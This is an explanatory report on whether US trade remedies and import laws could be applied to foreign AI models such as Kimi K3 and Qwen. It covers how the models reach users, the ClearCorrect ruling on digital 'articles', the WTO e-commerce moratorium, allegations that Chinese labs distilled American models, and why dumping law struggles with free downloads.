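# Could trade remedies such as anti-dumping duties or import bans govern foreign AI models?

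## What are trade remedies, and how does a foreign AI model reach its users?

Trade remedies are extra charges or limits that governments put on imports that harm a domestic industry. They usually apply to physical goods such as steel and solar panels. Governments, especially that of the United States, are now looking for ways to restrict foreign AI models, most of them Chinese, and trade law already has tools for dealing with cheap foreign products. But those tools are designed for products sold across a border, and many foreign models reach their users as files that anyone can copy for free.

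The question became urgent on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, launched Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In its launch post on the Kimi site, Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed the strongest proprietary models of the day, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, but reported that it beat the other models in the company's tests. K3 also came first on a leaderboard for frontend coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), based on blind testing by developers, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Customers could use K3 at once through Moonshot's website and coding tools, or connect their own software to it. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, observes that Chinese labs charge far less for such access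 than their foreign competitors.

Eleven days later Moonshot released K3's weights for free. Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that developers could now download, adapt and use the model themselves. Moonshot AI's Chinese-language release note, *Kimi K3开放日*, allowed free use for in-house research and development and inside products for end users, and left other uses to the terms of the K3 licence. By the end of July, users could therefore get K3 either as a service from a Chinese company or as a free download.

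*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) recounts how K3 revived talk in Washington of limits on Chinese models. In early December 2026, the US had no general ban on foreign AI models in force. Washington was relying on procurement exclusions, technical defences and domestic competition, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November, officials were considering a disclosure rule as a way to avoid new restrictions, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

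### Trade remedies and the wider trade restrictions

Strictly speaking, there are three trade remedies. An anti-dumping duty is a charge on imports that a foreign company sells for less than their normal value, usually the price of the same goods in its home market. If there is no usable home price, investigators can calculate the normal value by adding overheads and profit to the cost of production. For example, if a manufacturer sells a machine part for $10 at home and $7 to American importers, the duty is the $3 difference, about 43% of the export price.

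A countervailing duty offsets a foreign government's subsidy. If the manufacturer's government paid it $2 for every part it made, the duty would be $2 a part. Safeguards are temporary tariffs or quotas against a surge of imports that seriously injures a domestic industry. They don't require unfair conduct, and they normally apply to imports from every country.

Two American agencies handle dumping and subsidy cases under the Tariff Act of 1930. A case usually begins when domestic producers, or a union or trade association on their behalf, file a petition. The Commerce Department determines whether dumping or a subsidy exists and how large it is. The US International Trade Commission, an independent agency, decides whether the imports materially injure an American industry, threaten to do so, or hold back the creation of one. If both agencies find against the imports, Commerce issues an order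 and customs officers collect the duty from the importer. The president does not decide these cases, but does decide safeguard cases under the Trade Act of 1974, after the Commission investigates and makes a recommendation.

Importers can keep bringing in a product if they pay the duty on it. The duty is meant to restore a price at which domestic producers can compete.

Officials or legislators can impose wider trade restrictions by pointing to a danger, without showing an injured competitor or an unfair price. These restrictions include national-security limits on imports, sanctions, equipment bans, app bans and the Commerce Department's power to prohibit transactions in information and communications technology tied to a foreign adversary (the ICTS rules). The result is usually a prohibition, although national-security import limits often take the form of tariffs. Procurement exclusions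 are narrower because they bar only a government, and often its contractors, from buying or using a product.

The family of tools that suits AI models depends partly on the complaint. A duty might satisfy an American developer that loses customers to K3, but making K3 more expensive does little for an official who fears it has hidden flaws.

### Weights, hosted models and derivatives

In July, Moonshot published K3's weights, the numbers that make up the model, as ordinary computer files. At one byte per number, the weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. But running the model takes a rack of specialised chips, so in practice most users of a model this size will need a company with a data centre to run it for them. Much smaller models run on a laptop.

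A developer can keep a trained model's weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, or it can publish the weights. A model that users reach on someone else's servers is called hosted, and one with published weights is called open-weight. K3 is both. Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source. Luong reserves "fully open-source" for releases that also include the code and training data, and most Chinese models that people call open come with neither a full training recipe nor the data. The number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, according to counts from the research group Epoch AI that Luong cites. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has also started to publish the weights of some flagship models, according to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

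Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that publication is hard to undo because the developer loses control of the weights. Anyone with a copy can also change the model. Developers train a model further on their own data (fine-tuning), add a small set of extra trained numbers (an adapter), merge two models, or compress one so that it runs on cheaper hardware (quantization). Each of these methods produces a derivative model, and people make further derivatives from those.

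A model's nationality can be unclear. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, passed the reasoning style of its R1 model to a family of smaller models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Some of those smaller models were built from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and others from Llama, from the American company Meta. It is not obvious whether a Llama model that DeepSeek has trained further counts as American or Chinese, and regulators writing a rule against "Chinese models" would have to decide.

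### Four routes to a user

The most familiar way for a foreign AI model to reach users is through the developer's own app or website. The user's question goes to the developer's servers, which send back an answer. DeepSeek's R1 spread this way in 2025, when it overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded model on the US App Store, according to the Pakistani newspaper The News. The seller is foreign, and if its servers are abroad, data crosses the border with every message. Many people use only the free version, so there may be no payment.

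Businesses more often use a paid API, a programming interface through which their software sends text to the model and receives text back. The developer charges by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. An API on foreign servers has all the usual elements of a trade case: a foreign seller, a price, and something that crosses the border, although the customer is buying a service.

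When users download a foreign model's weights, they don't buy anything from the developer. The developer uploads the files to a model hub, such as the American company Hugging Face, and users copy them from there. An American business can run its copy on its own machines, or pay an American cloud company that has downloaded the weights and rents out access to the model. In the cloud case, one American company pays another. The weights cross a border at least once, when the developer uploads them. Whether a later download crosses one depends on where the hub stores its copies, which the user rarely knows.

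The best-documented example is Airbnb, the short-term rental company. It runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and both Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). This is the normal arrangement, but some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the joint investigation that obtained these disclosures, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. If such an agreement included a fee, the transaction would again involve a payment and a foreign party.

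A foreign model can also reach users inside a domestic product. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's customers deal with Anysphere, and they learned of the Chinese base only after an independent developer identified it, IANS reported. Airbnb's users are even further removed from the source. Its assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, who are there to sort out a booking and have not chosen an AI model. The two committees wrote that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

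| Route | Foreign seller? | Payment to the foreign developer? | What crosses the border? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App or website | Yes | Sometimes; many users pay nothing | Questions and answers, if the servers are abroad |
| Paid API on foreign servers | Yes | Yes, by the token | Questions and answers, on every call |
| Downloaded weights, run locally or by a domestic cloud company | No | Usually none, unless the licence requires a deal | The files, at least once |
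| Domestic product built on the model | No | Usually none, unless the licence requires a deal | Normally nothing when the customer buys or uses it |

### How widely Americans use Chinese models

Nobody has a good measure of how much foreign AI models are used. Sales data miss most of the use because companies like Airbnb and DoorDash pay the developer nothing, so researchers instead count the copies downloaded from model hubs.

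One popular measure is the number of derivatives. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face at the end of 2025, the largest family on the site. By August 2026 the total was 151,448, or 2.6 times Meta's, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba gave a figure of over 300,000 in an emailed statement cited by Fortune (2026). The difference may be derivatives on other hubs, since CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, gives both numbers and describes the smaller one as covering only Hugging Face.

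The derivative count can overstate or understate how much a model is used. According to Luong's notes on method, it includes fine-tuned models, adapters, merges and compressed copies, but only if someone uploads them to Hugging Face. Ten compressed versions of one model therefore count as ten derivatives, while the version that Airbnb runs for its support desk would count only if the company published it.

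Download figures are also hard to interpret. Hugging Face (2026) attributes 41% of downloads over the past year to Chinese models, more than to any other country's, and the House committees repeated the number in their November report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But Hugging Face also attributes about half of all downloads to individuals and scattered groups with no clear home country. If both figures covered the same downloads, the United States and all other countries would together account for less than a tenth of them. It is more likely that the 41% excludes models without a clear home country or that the two figures cover different periods.

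Download counts give little idea of how many businesses use a near-frontier Chinese model, because they mostly track small, older models that software fetches repeatedly. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads from the site to date, and no model released in 2026 had reached the top 25 by August. K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) reduces the noise by following about 1,500 main models and combining downloads with derivatives, performance and shares of actual usage. It finds that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, which seems the safest of these claims.

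OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, can measure use directly. In December 2025 it published a study with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Over the year studied, Chinese open models handled about 13% of the tokens on OpenRouter in an average week and nearly 30% in the busiest ones. OpenRouter's customers are developers who tend to try different models. Its data mostly excludes large companies with direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone who runs weights privately. These shares also don't show where the models were hosted, because OpenRouter can send a request for a Chinese model to an American host.

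The most quoted figure, that around 80% of US AI startups use Chinese open models, is also the weakest. It appears in press reports, including one in The News. Luong traces it to a rough estimate by one partner at Andreessen Horowitz, though she too applies it to American startups in general. The firm itself gives 80% only as the share of Chinese tools "among developers building with open source tools", which leaves out everyone who builds only on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If a quarter of startups built on open models, the estimate would mean that a fifth of all startups used Chinese ones.

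Company-level evidence is more solid but scarce. The House committees examined three firms as illustrations, not as a sample. DoorDash, a delivery company, told them that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs, and that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It did all this without receiving an invoice from China.

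## Does trade law treat a downloaded model as an import?

For most purposes, trade law does not treat a downloaded model as an import. American import laws cover "articles" or "merchandise", words Congress chose when imports arrived by ship, and in 2015 a federal appeals court limited one of the most important of these laws to material things. Customs officers also charge no duty on software that arrives over the internet. So when an engineer at DoorDash downloads a Chinese model, nobody declares or values it, and no port official can refuse it.

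The law is not fully settled. The customs service has treated software sent over the internet as imported merchandise but has collected no duty on it. Judges and agencies have disagreed about what counts as an "article," and one trade statute, Section 301, covers services as well as goods.

### ClearCorrect and the meaning of "articles"

The 2015 case began when Align Technology, which makes Invisalign, the clear plastic aligners that straighten teeth in small steps, accused a rival, ClearCorrect, of infringing seven of its patents. Align complained to the International Trade Commission (ITC), the agency that also judges injury in dumping cases. Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets the ITC act against unfair practices in the import trade, mostly imports that infringe American patents, copyrights or trademarks. The ITC can issue an exclusion order, requiring customs officers to stop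 the goods at the border, or a cease-and-desist order against a company.

ClearCorrect's American company scanned a physical model of the patient's teeth and sent the scan to an affiliate in Pakistan. The affiliate moved the virtual teeth into their final position, made a digital model of each step along the way, and sent the files back over the internet. The American company then 3D-printed the models and moulded an aligner over each one. Only data arrived from Pakistan, so Align's case depended on whether data could be an "article".

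In April 2014 the ITC decided that a digital file could be an article. It reasoned that people in the 1920s understood an article as an identifiable item that someone could trade or use, and that such a file fits that description. It ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the files. Align had not asked for an exclusion order, according to the law firm Venable (2015). ClearCorrect appealed to the Federal Circuit, which reviews the ITC's Section 337 decisions.

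On 10 November 2015, the Federal Circuit reversed the ITC by two votes to one in *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission*. Chief Judge Sharon Prost's majority opinion held that "articles" means "material things" and that the ITC had no jurisdiction. Congress had not defined the word for Section 337, so Prost started with dictionaries from around 1922, when the wording first entered the law. Nearly all of them defined an article as a material thing. The ITC had relied on a vaguer entry in the 1924 Webster's, but Prost pointed out that the examples in that entry, which included salt, were physical.

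Her argument from the rest of the statute bears more directly on AI models. Section 337 allows the government to seize articles, and it requires the Treasury to warn "ports of entry" about goods that the ITC has barred. Nobody can seize a transmission or turn it back at a port. Until 1974 exclusion was also the only remedy, so on the ITC's reading Congress would have covered a class of imports without any way to stop them. Congress added cease-and-desist orders that year as a milder alternative to exclusion, but for digital files they would be the only remedy.

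Judge Pauline Newman dissented from the Federal Circuit's decision, arguing that Congress wrote Section 337 to catch every form of unfair import competition and could not have meant to leave out technologies nobody had yet invented. She noted that another section of the same act defines an article to include "any commodity". She also objected that the ITC could now stop a program on a disc but not the same program sent electronically, a distinction the ITC itself had called "anomalous" in 1998. Prost left that gap open, noting that the data in this case had not arrived "on a physical medium such as a compact disk or thumb drive".

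Newman is more convincing on consistency, but Prost's worry about enforcement is hard to dismiss for open weights. ClearCorrect was one company with an American business, and it could have obeyed an order to stop. Thousands of people download Qwen, each bringing in a separate copy, and a Chinese developer may have no American office to receive an order. The ITC might try an order against the model hub instead, but it would first have to show that the hub itself violated Section 337.

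The full Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case on 31 March 2016, and only Newman was recorded as dissenting. Prost and Judge Kathleen O'Malley, joined by Judge Evan Wallach, wrote that Congress had acted expressly when it wanted to extend older laws to the digital world, and that any change to Section 337 was up to Congress. O'Malley had already pointed to the Online Protection and Enforcement of Digital Trade Act, a 2011 bill that would have given the ITC power over digital imports but never passed.

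The Supreme Court's later decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes it harder for the ITC to try again on its own. The ITC had asked the Federal Circuit to defer to its reading of "articles" under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. *Loper Bright* abolished that doctrine, so a wider meaning would now have to come from Congress or the courts.

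### A download owes no duty

In 1998 a Pittsburgh company called Intellectronix asked the customs service whether it would owe duty on software modules that it planned to buy from programmers in Eastern Europe and India and receive over the internet. It would then resell the modules or build them into its own products. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (1998), in the ruling *Internet; Importation*, held that the software was merchandise and that bringing it in over the internet was an importation, just as bringing it in by ship would have been. But it also ruled that Intellectronix owed no duty and did not have to file an entry, the declaration that importers normally make.

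The exemption comes from a general note to the tariff schedule, the official list of goods and their duty rates. The note lists "telecommunications transmissions" among the things that are not goods subject to the schedule. The exemption was in General Note 16(b) in the USITC's 1997 edition and is now in General Note 3(e). The current customs regulation, eCFR's *Entry required*, still excuses everything on the note's list from customs entry.

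Newman used the 1998 ruling to argue that a download can be merchandise and still be exempt from duty. Prost took the exemption as a sign that Congress had never meant the tariff laws to cover electronic data. Both readings are coherent, but the ruling fits open weights poorly. Customs called the software merchandise because Intellectronix would buy and sell it. Airbnb doesn't buy Qwen's weights, so a government lawyer would have to argue that models are the kind of thing people ordinarily trade, even though Qwen's weights are free.

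Shipping the weights on a disc would get around General Note 3(e), but the tariff would be small. In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Valuation of CD-ROM subscription software* (2002), Porsche's American subsidiary asked how to value discs of its dealers' diagnostic software. Customs told it to count only the carrier, meaning the disc without the software. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would fit on a single data tape. If the tape cost $100, a 25% duty would come to $25, whatever Moonshot had spent on training the model. Customs might value a flash drive differently, because the international decision behind this practice does not treat semiconductors as a carrier.

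### Sections 232, 201 and 301

*ClearCorrect* settles the meaning of "articles" only for Section 337. In refusing the rehearing, Prost and O'Malley insisted that the word's meaning in other statutes had no bearing on the case. By the same reasoning, its meaning in Section 337 does not determine how the other import laws apply, so each must be read separately.

Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the Commerce Department has up to 270 days to investigate whether imports of an article threaten to impair national security, and the president can then "adjust" those imports with tariffs, quotas or other limits. Presidents have used the power on steel and aluminium. To use it on K3, Commerce would have to treat a file as an article, and a percentage tariff on a free file would raise nothing. An outright limit wouldn't depend on the price, but customs officers would have no shipment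 to stop. The statute also covers an article's "derivatives". In practice the term has meant products such as steel nails, and an American company that builds a derivative model from a Chinese one inside the United States isn't importing the result.

Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974, the safeguard law, applies when an article is imported "in such increased quantities" that it seriously injures an American industry. The government has a decent argument that files are articles under this law. The same act provides aid to workers who lose their jobs to imports, and in 2006 the Court of International Trade, which hears customs and trade disputes, held that an article under that programme need not be tangible. The Labor Department adopted a similar rule for software the same year. Judges Prost and O'Malley dismissed these decisions as specific to worker protection. Even if a court accepted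 them for safeguards, the ITC would have to measure a surge in imports. Customs doesn't count downloads because nobody files an entry for them, so the ITC would have to rely on the model hubs' own unreliable download figures.

Section 301 of the same act, by contrast, covers services as well as goods. According to the U.S. Code (2024), the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade official, may impose duties or import restrictions on a country's goods and "fees or restrictions on the services of" that country. The government therefore wouldn't need to prove that an answer from a server in China is an article. It recently used Section 301 on services when it began charging port fees to Chinese ship operators in October 2025, though it suspended the fees the next month as part of a truce with Beijing.

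To act under Section 301, the Trade Representative must find that an act, policy or practice of a foreign country is unfair and burdens American commerce. A Chinese subsidy programme or a failure to protect American intellectual property might qualify, but a low price set by a private company would not. The power also suits hosted models much better than downloads. A restriction on Moonshot's API would apply to a service from China, but no one in China is providing a service when Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States.

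| Law | What it covers | App or API on Chinese servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 337 | Unfair acts in importing "articles" | No, since the answers are electronic data | No, after *ClearCorrect* |
| Section 232 | Imports of an "article" that threaten national security | Doubtful | Doubtful, and a percentage tariff on a free file is zero |
| Section 201 | Surges of an "article" that injure an industry | Doubtful | Arguable, but customs has no count of the imports |
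| Section 301 | Goods and services of a country whose government acts unfairly | Yes | Weak, since a local copy involves no Chinese service |

### The lapsed promise not to tax transmissions

The United States had also promised other members of the World Trade Organization not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions, but the promise lapsed at the end of March 2026. Members first made it in 1998 and regularly renewed it, according to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) from the Canadian think tank IISD. They failed to renew it at their March ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon.

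The dispute was partly about how long an extension should last, according to Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). The United States, with support from the EU and Japan, wanted a long or permanent one. The Indian news site The Wire names India among the opponents, while GS Times' *WTO-MC14 fails to renew e-commerce moratorium* blames Brazil and Turkey. This was the moratorium's second lapse. It also lapsed in 1999, and members restored it in 2001, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, although some accounts, including the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026), describe the latest lapse as the first since 1998.

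Little changed in practice. The United States and 22 other members, including Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom, quickly agreed not to impose such duties at least until the WTO's General Council met in May. According to WITA's *The WTO Limps Out of MC14*, another group of 66 pledged to start ratifying a separate agreement on electronic commerce, which prohibits the duties among its members. In July, IISD reported that WTO members still had no consensus on an extension.

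The moratorium's lapse removed one obstacle to taxing Chinese models but left others. Several American trade agreements contain their own ban on such duties, according to Hogan Lovells, and General Note 3(e) remains part of American law. The United States has also been the strongest defender of duty-free transmissions, and a tariff on Qwen would give other governments an excuse to tax American software and models, which they buy in much larger amounts. The moratorium covered only duties, so it never prevented a government from prohibiting foreign models.

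Members also disagree about what the promise covered. The World Trade Institute (2026), a research centre in Bern, explains that "electronic transmissions" means the medium of transmission and, on some interpretations, the digital content as well. If the term covers only the medium, governments could always have taxed the software itself. Indonesia prepared to do this in 2018 by adding software and other digital products to its tariff schedule at a rate of zero.

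### Goods or services?

WTO members have never resolved the older question of whether products delivered online are goods, covered by the GATT, or services, covered by the GATS. The WTO's definition of electronic commerce, quoted by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, includes the delivery of "goods and services by electronic means", so it does not settle the question. The EU has long maintained that electronic deliveries are services. In 2015 Congress told American negotiators to ensure that digital products are treated at least as well as the same products in physical form, which is closer to treating them as goods.

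Using a hosted model is much like consulting an accountant abroad, so it is easy to classify as a service. Downloaded weights are harder to classify. They resemble a good because a user can store them, copy them and run them for years without contacting the developer, and because they are identical to weights delivered on a tape. But they are intangible, and the user gets permission to use them under a licence, which can set conditions on later use, as K3's does.

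WTO rules provide for anti-dumping duties on goods but not on services, so a government that classified model weights as a service would give up the best-known trade remedy. Under the GATS, a country's duty to admit foreign suppliers of a service depends largely on what it promised for each sector. A government can't easily classify weights as goods when it wants to tax them and as services when it wants to keep them out.

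### Distillation as a test case

American complaints about Chinese models are often about theft, and Section 337 covers unfair imports. The distillation of American models is therefore a good test of how far the law reaches.

The accusations grew over 2026. In February, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, according to written testimony Yusuf Mahmood gave that spring. TechRadar reported that a State Department cable told US diplomats to raise the "extraction and distillation" of American models with foreign governments, and that it named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By July, US officials were accusing Moonshot of intellectual property theft over K3.

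In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objected to its scale and to the companies' use of shared premium subscriptions and grey-market proxies, known as "transfer stations", that hide where a request comes from. They wrote that Moonshot had used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Later that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026).

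A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory's allegations as groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and said China would retaliate if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, saying that China takes intellectual property protection seriously.

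Some independent researchers also told the South China Morning Post in July that there was no good evidence against K3, and others credited its technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). They spoke some weeks before the advisory, so they were responding to much thinner claims.

Critics have also objected that Fable 5 came out too late for K3 to have been distilled from it. Because a lab needs months to train a model that large, this is a strong objection to the idea that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5, but a weaker one to what the agencies alleged. Labs usually add distilled data near the end of training, during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the agencies listed both among the things Moonshot had distilled. A few weeks of access could have been enough for that.

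The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are a bigger problem. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled American models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, since DeepSeek kept updating it, but even then their end date is wrong. These discrepancies don't show that DeepSeek is innocent, but a court would want the underlying records before relying on the agencies' list of models.

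### Could the ITC exclude a distilled model?

If the evidence held up and Anthropic asked the ITC to exclude K3, the agency could probably find an unfair act. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), the Federal Circuit let it block cast steel railway wheels that a Chinese company had made using stolen trade secrets, even though the theft took place in China. Anthropic would also have to show that K3 threatened substantial injury to an American industry, which is at least arguable.

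The case would then fail for the same reason Align's did. Americans get K3 as answers from Moonshot's servers or as files downloaded from a hub, and under *ClearCorrect* neither counts as an article. Section 337 also would not apply to an American cloud company that sells access to its own copy, because the law covers sales after importation only if someone has imported an article.

The ITC still has power over physical goods. It could act against a tape containing K3's weights or, more plausibly, against a phone, car or robot that arrives with a smaller distilled model installed. A manufacturer could get around such an order by shipping the device without the model and letting the buyer download it.

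Section 301 would be a better fit, but only if the Trade Representative could tie the distillation to the Chinese government. The government's "likely awareness" of what private companies are doing falls short of a policy. If the finding held, the tariffs or other penalties wouldn't have to target models. In 2018 the United States responded to a Section 301 finding about Chinese technology practices with tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods.

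### Theft or breach of contract?

*ClearCorrect* does not stop an American developer from suing in an ordinary court, as Prost noted. To do so, the developer would have to decide what to accuse the Chinese lab of.

Breach of contract is the simpler claim. The agencies describe the distillation as a violation of the American companies' terms of use, which anyone who opens an account must accept. But because of the transfer stations, the account holder may be an obscure reseller and not Moonshot. An American judgment is also hard to collect in China. A contract binds only the parties to it, and Airbnb never promised Anthropic anything about K3.

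Trade-secret theft would be a more serious charge but harder to prove. Under federal law, the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the defendant must have obtained it by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. A developer keeps its weights secret but sends the model's outputs to anyone who pays. Its strongest trade-secret claim would probably be over the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which some developers hide and which the agencies say Chinese labs have extracted.

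The volume of copying may also help a claim. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a bot had copied millions of insurance quotes from a website, and a federal appeals court held that taking so many could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI company could argue that millions of exchanges with Claude reveal something no ordinary customer could learn.

Trade-secret law can also apply to people who use a secret knowing that someone else stole it, but an American company that keeps running K3 after the September advisory may not be liable under that rule. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California appeals court rejected a similar claim against Intel, which had run a supplier's software that allegedly contained secrets stolen from the supplier's competitor. The court held that running the program was not using the secrets inside it, and compared Intel to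 someone who eats a pie without ever seeing the recipe.

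## Could anti-dumping or anti-subsidy duties apply to a model that is free?

Anti-dumping duties almost certainly can't apply to a free model under current American law. They depend on a sale, and the Federal Circuit ruled in 1997 that giving a product away is not a sale. Anti-subsidy law does not strictly need a sale, so it comes closer to applying, but customs officers would still have nothing to collect. Paid access to a model on Chinese servers is a service, and the duties apply to goods.

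### Who calls it dumping?

In everyday speech, dumping means flooding a market with cheap goods to ruin the competition. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, report that some American commentators, whom they don't name, have compared the free Chinese releases to dumping, as an attempt to drive US labs out of business. They reject the comparison. The blogger bturtel makes a similar argument in *Flooding the AI Frontier* without using the word. He argues that China subsidised its manufacturers until they dominated solar panels and other industries, and that free models could likewise make it hard for American labs to justify spending billions on research. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee opened their November report with Huawei and DJI as examples of foreign technology that arrived "at a price American competitors cannot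 match".

In 1921, a House report on an early anti-dumping law described foreigners "dumping goods on our markets at less than cost or home value" until American industries collapsed. Officials don't have to prove a plan to destroy anyone, but the legal test is still narrower than the everyday idea of dumping, because undercutting OpenAI is not enough to meet it. Moonshot could charge a tenth of Anthropic's price without dumping if it charged Chinese customers the same and covered its costs.

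American politicians who want action on Chinese models have mostly asked for measures other than duties. In *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026), a July letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton proposed tighter chip export controls, a government-wide ban on contractors using Chinese models, and support for American open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has talked of sanctions on models that officials find to be stealing intellectual property, according to OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*.

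### A duty on graphite

A recent case involving active anode material, the graphite-based powder in the negative electrode of a lithium-ion battery, shows what the legal test requires. A coalition of five companies with American operations petitioned for duties on Chinese imports. In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced preliminary dumping rates of 93.50% for the exporters it listed and 102.72% for everyone else in China (*Preliminary Affirmative Determination in the Antidumping Duty Investigation of Active Anode Material*, 2025). Commerce based the higher rate on "adverse inferences", which it can draw against companies that don't cooperate.

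The rate comes from a simple formula:

margin = (normal value − export price) ÷ export price

The average import price in 2023 was about $4.12 a kilogram, although the statistics include some other graphite products. At that price, a 93.5% duty would add about $3.85, which implies a normal value of roughly $8.

Each legal step had an obvious starting point. The powder is merchandise with its own tariff codes. Battery makers pay for it, so there is an export price, and the petitioners are American companies in the same business. Commerce calculated the margin while the ITC examined whether the imports were harming the petitioners' industry. When a shipment arrives, an importer files an entry and pays a cash deposit.

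Anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties would be hard to apply to Kimi K3's weights at almost every step. It is doubtful that the weights are merchandise, although *ClearCorrect* does not settle the question for dumping cases. Moonshot licenses the weights instead of selling them, but this is a smaller obstacle because Congress amended the Tariff Act in 1984 to treat a lease as a sale if it amounts to one. The price is a much bigger obstacle.

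### Is a free sample a sale?

The Japanese company NSK gave free sample bearings to potential customers in the United States while its bearings were subject to an anti-dumping order. The US Commerce Department counted the samples as sales at a price of zero, which lowered NSK's average American price and raised its dumping margin.

NSK objected that nobody had bought the samples. Commerce replied that a change of ownership was enough, since otherwise an exporter's cheapest transactions would escape review. It also argued that NSK had received something in return, because customers who liked the samples might start buying from it. The Court of International Trade ruled for Commerce in *NSK Ltd. v. United States*, agreeing that exempting free goods would open a loophole.

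The appeal court, the Federal Circuit, disagreed in *NSK Ltd. v. United States* (1997). It held that a sale requires both a transfer of ownership and consideration, meaning something of value given in return. NSK had received nothing in return for the samples, so Commerce had to leave them out. In a later case about the bearing maker SKF, the Court of International Trade ordered Commerce to do the same, and Commerce agreed that it should.

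The loophole that worried Commerce is much larger for AI models. NSK gave away a few bearings to sell many more, whereas Moonshot gives K3's weights to everyone. Moonshot gains publicity and potential customers, but Commerce pointed to the same kind of benefits in NSK's case and lost.

Commerce might still find a sale if a licence required something in return. The Supreme Court has accepted that anti-dumping law covers payment in goods as well as cash. A fee for large commercial users would clearly count as payment, and a requirement to share improvements with the developer might. But a company has not bought the weights if it downloads them under a permissive licence and gives nothing in return.

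If Congress told Commerce to treat a free download as a sale at zero, the dumping margin would be undefined, because the formula divides by the export price. With a normal value of $10, an export price of $1 gives a margin of 900%, and an export price of 10 cents gives 9,900%. Commerce avoided this problem with NSK by averaging the samples with paid sales, but K3's weights normally have no paid sales to average with.

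Commerce could avoid dividing by an export price of zero by charging a fixed sum per download. The statute sets the duty by subtracting export price from normal value, and Commerce has charged duties on Chinese garlic by the kilogram. It would still need a normal value for a free file.

### What is the normal value of free weights?

If Commerce used the home-market price, it would find no dumping, because K3's weights are free in China too.

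Commerce doesn't base normal value on home prices in Chinese cases, however, because it classes China as a non-market economy and assumes that the state distorts prices there. Instead, it lists what the producer used, such as hours of labour, materials and energy, and values each at prices from a market economy at a similar level of development, preferably one that makes comparable goods. It then adds overheads and profit. This method could give K3 a positive normal value. But Commerce usually takes these prices from countries such as Malaysia, Turkey and Bulgaria, and none of them is known for training models of K3's size.

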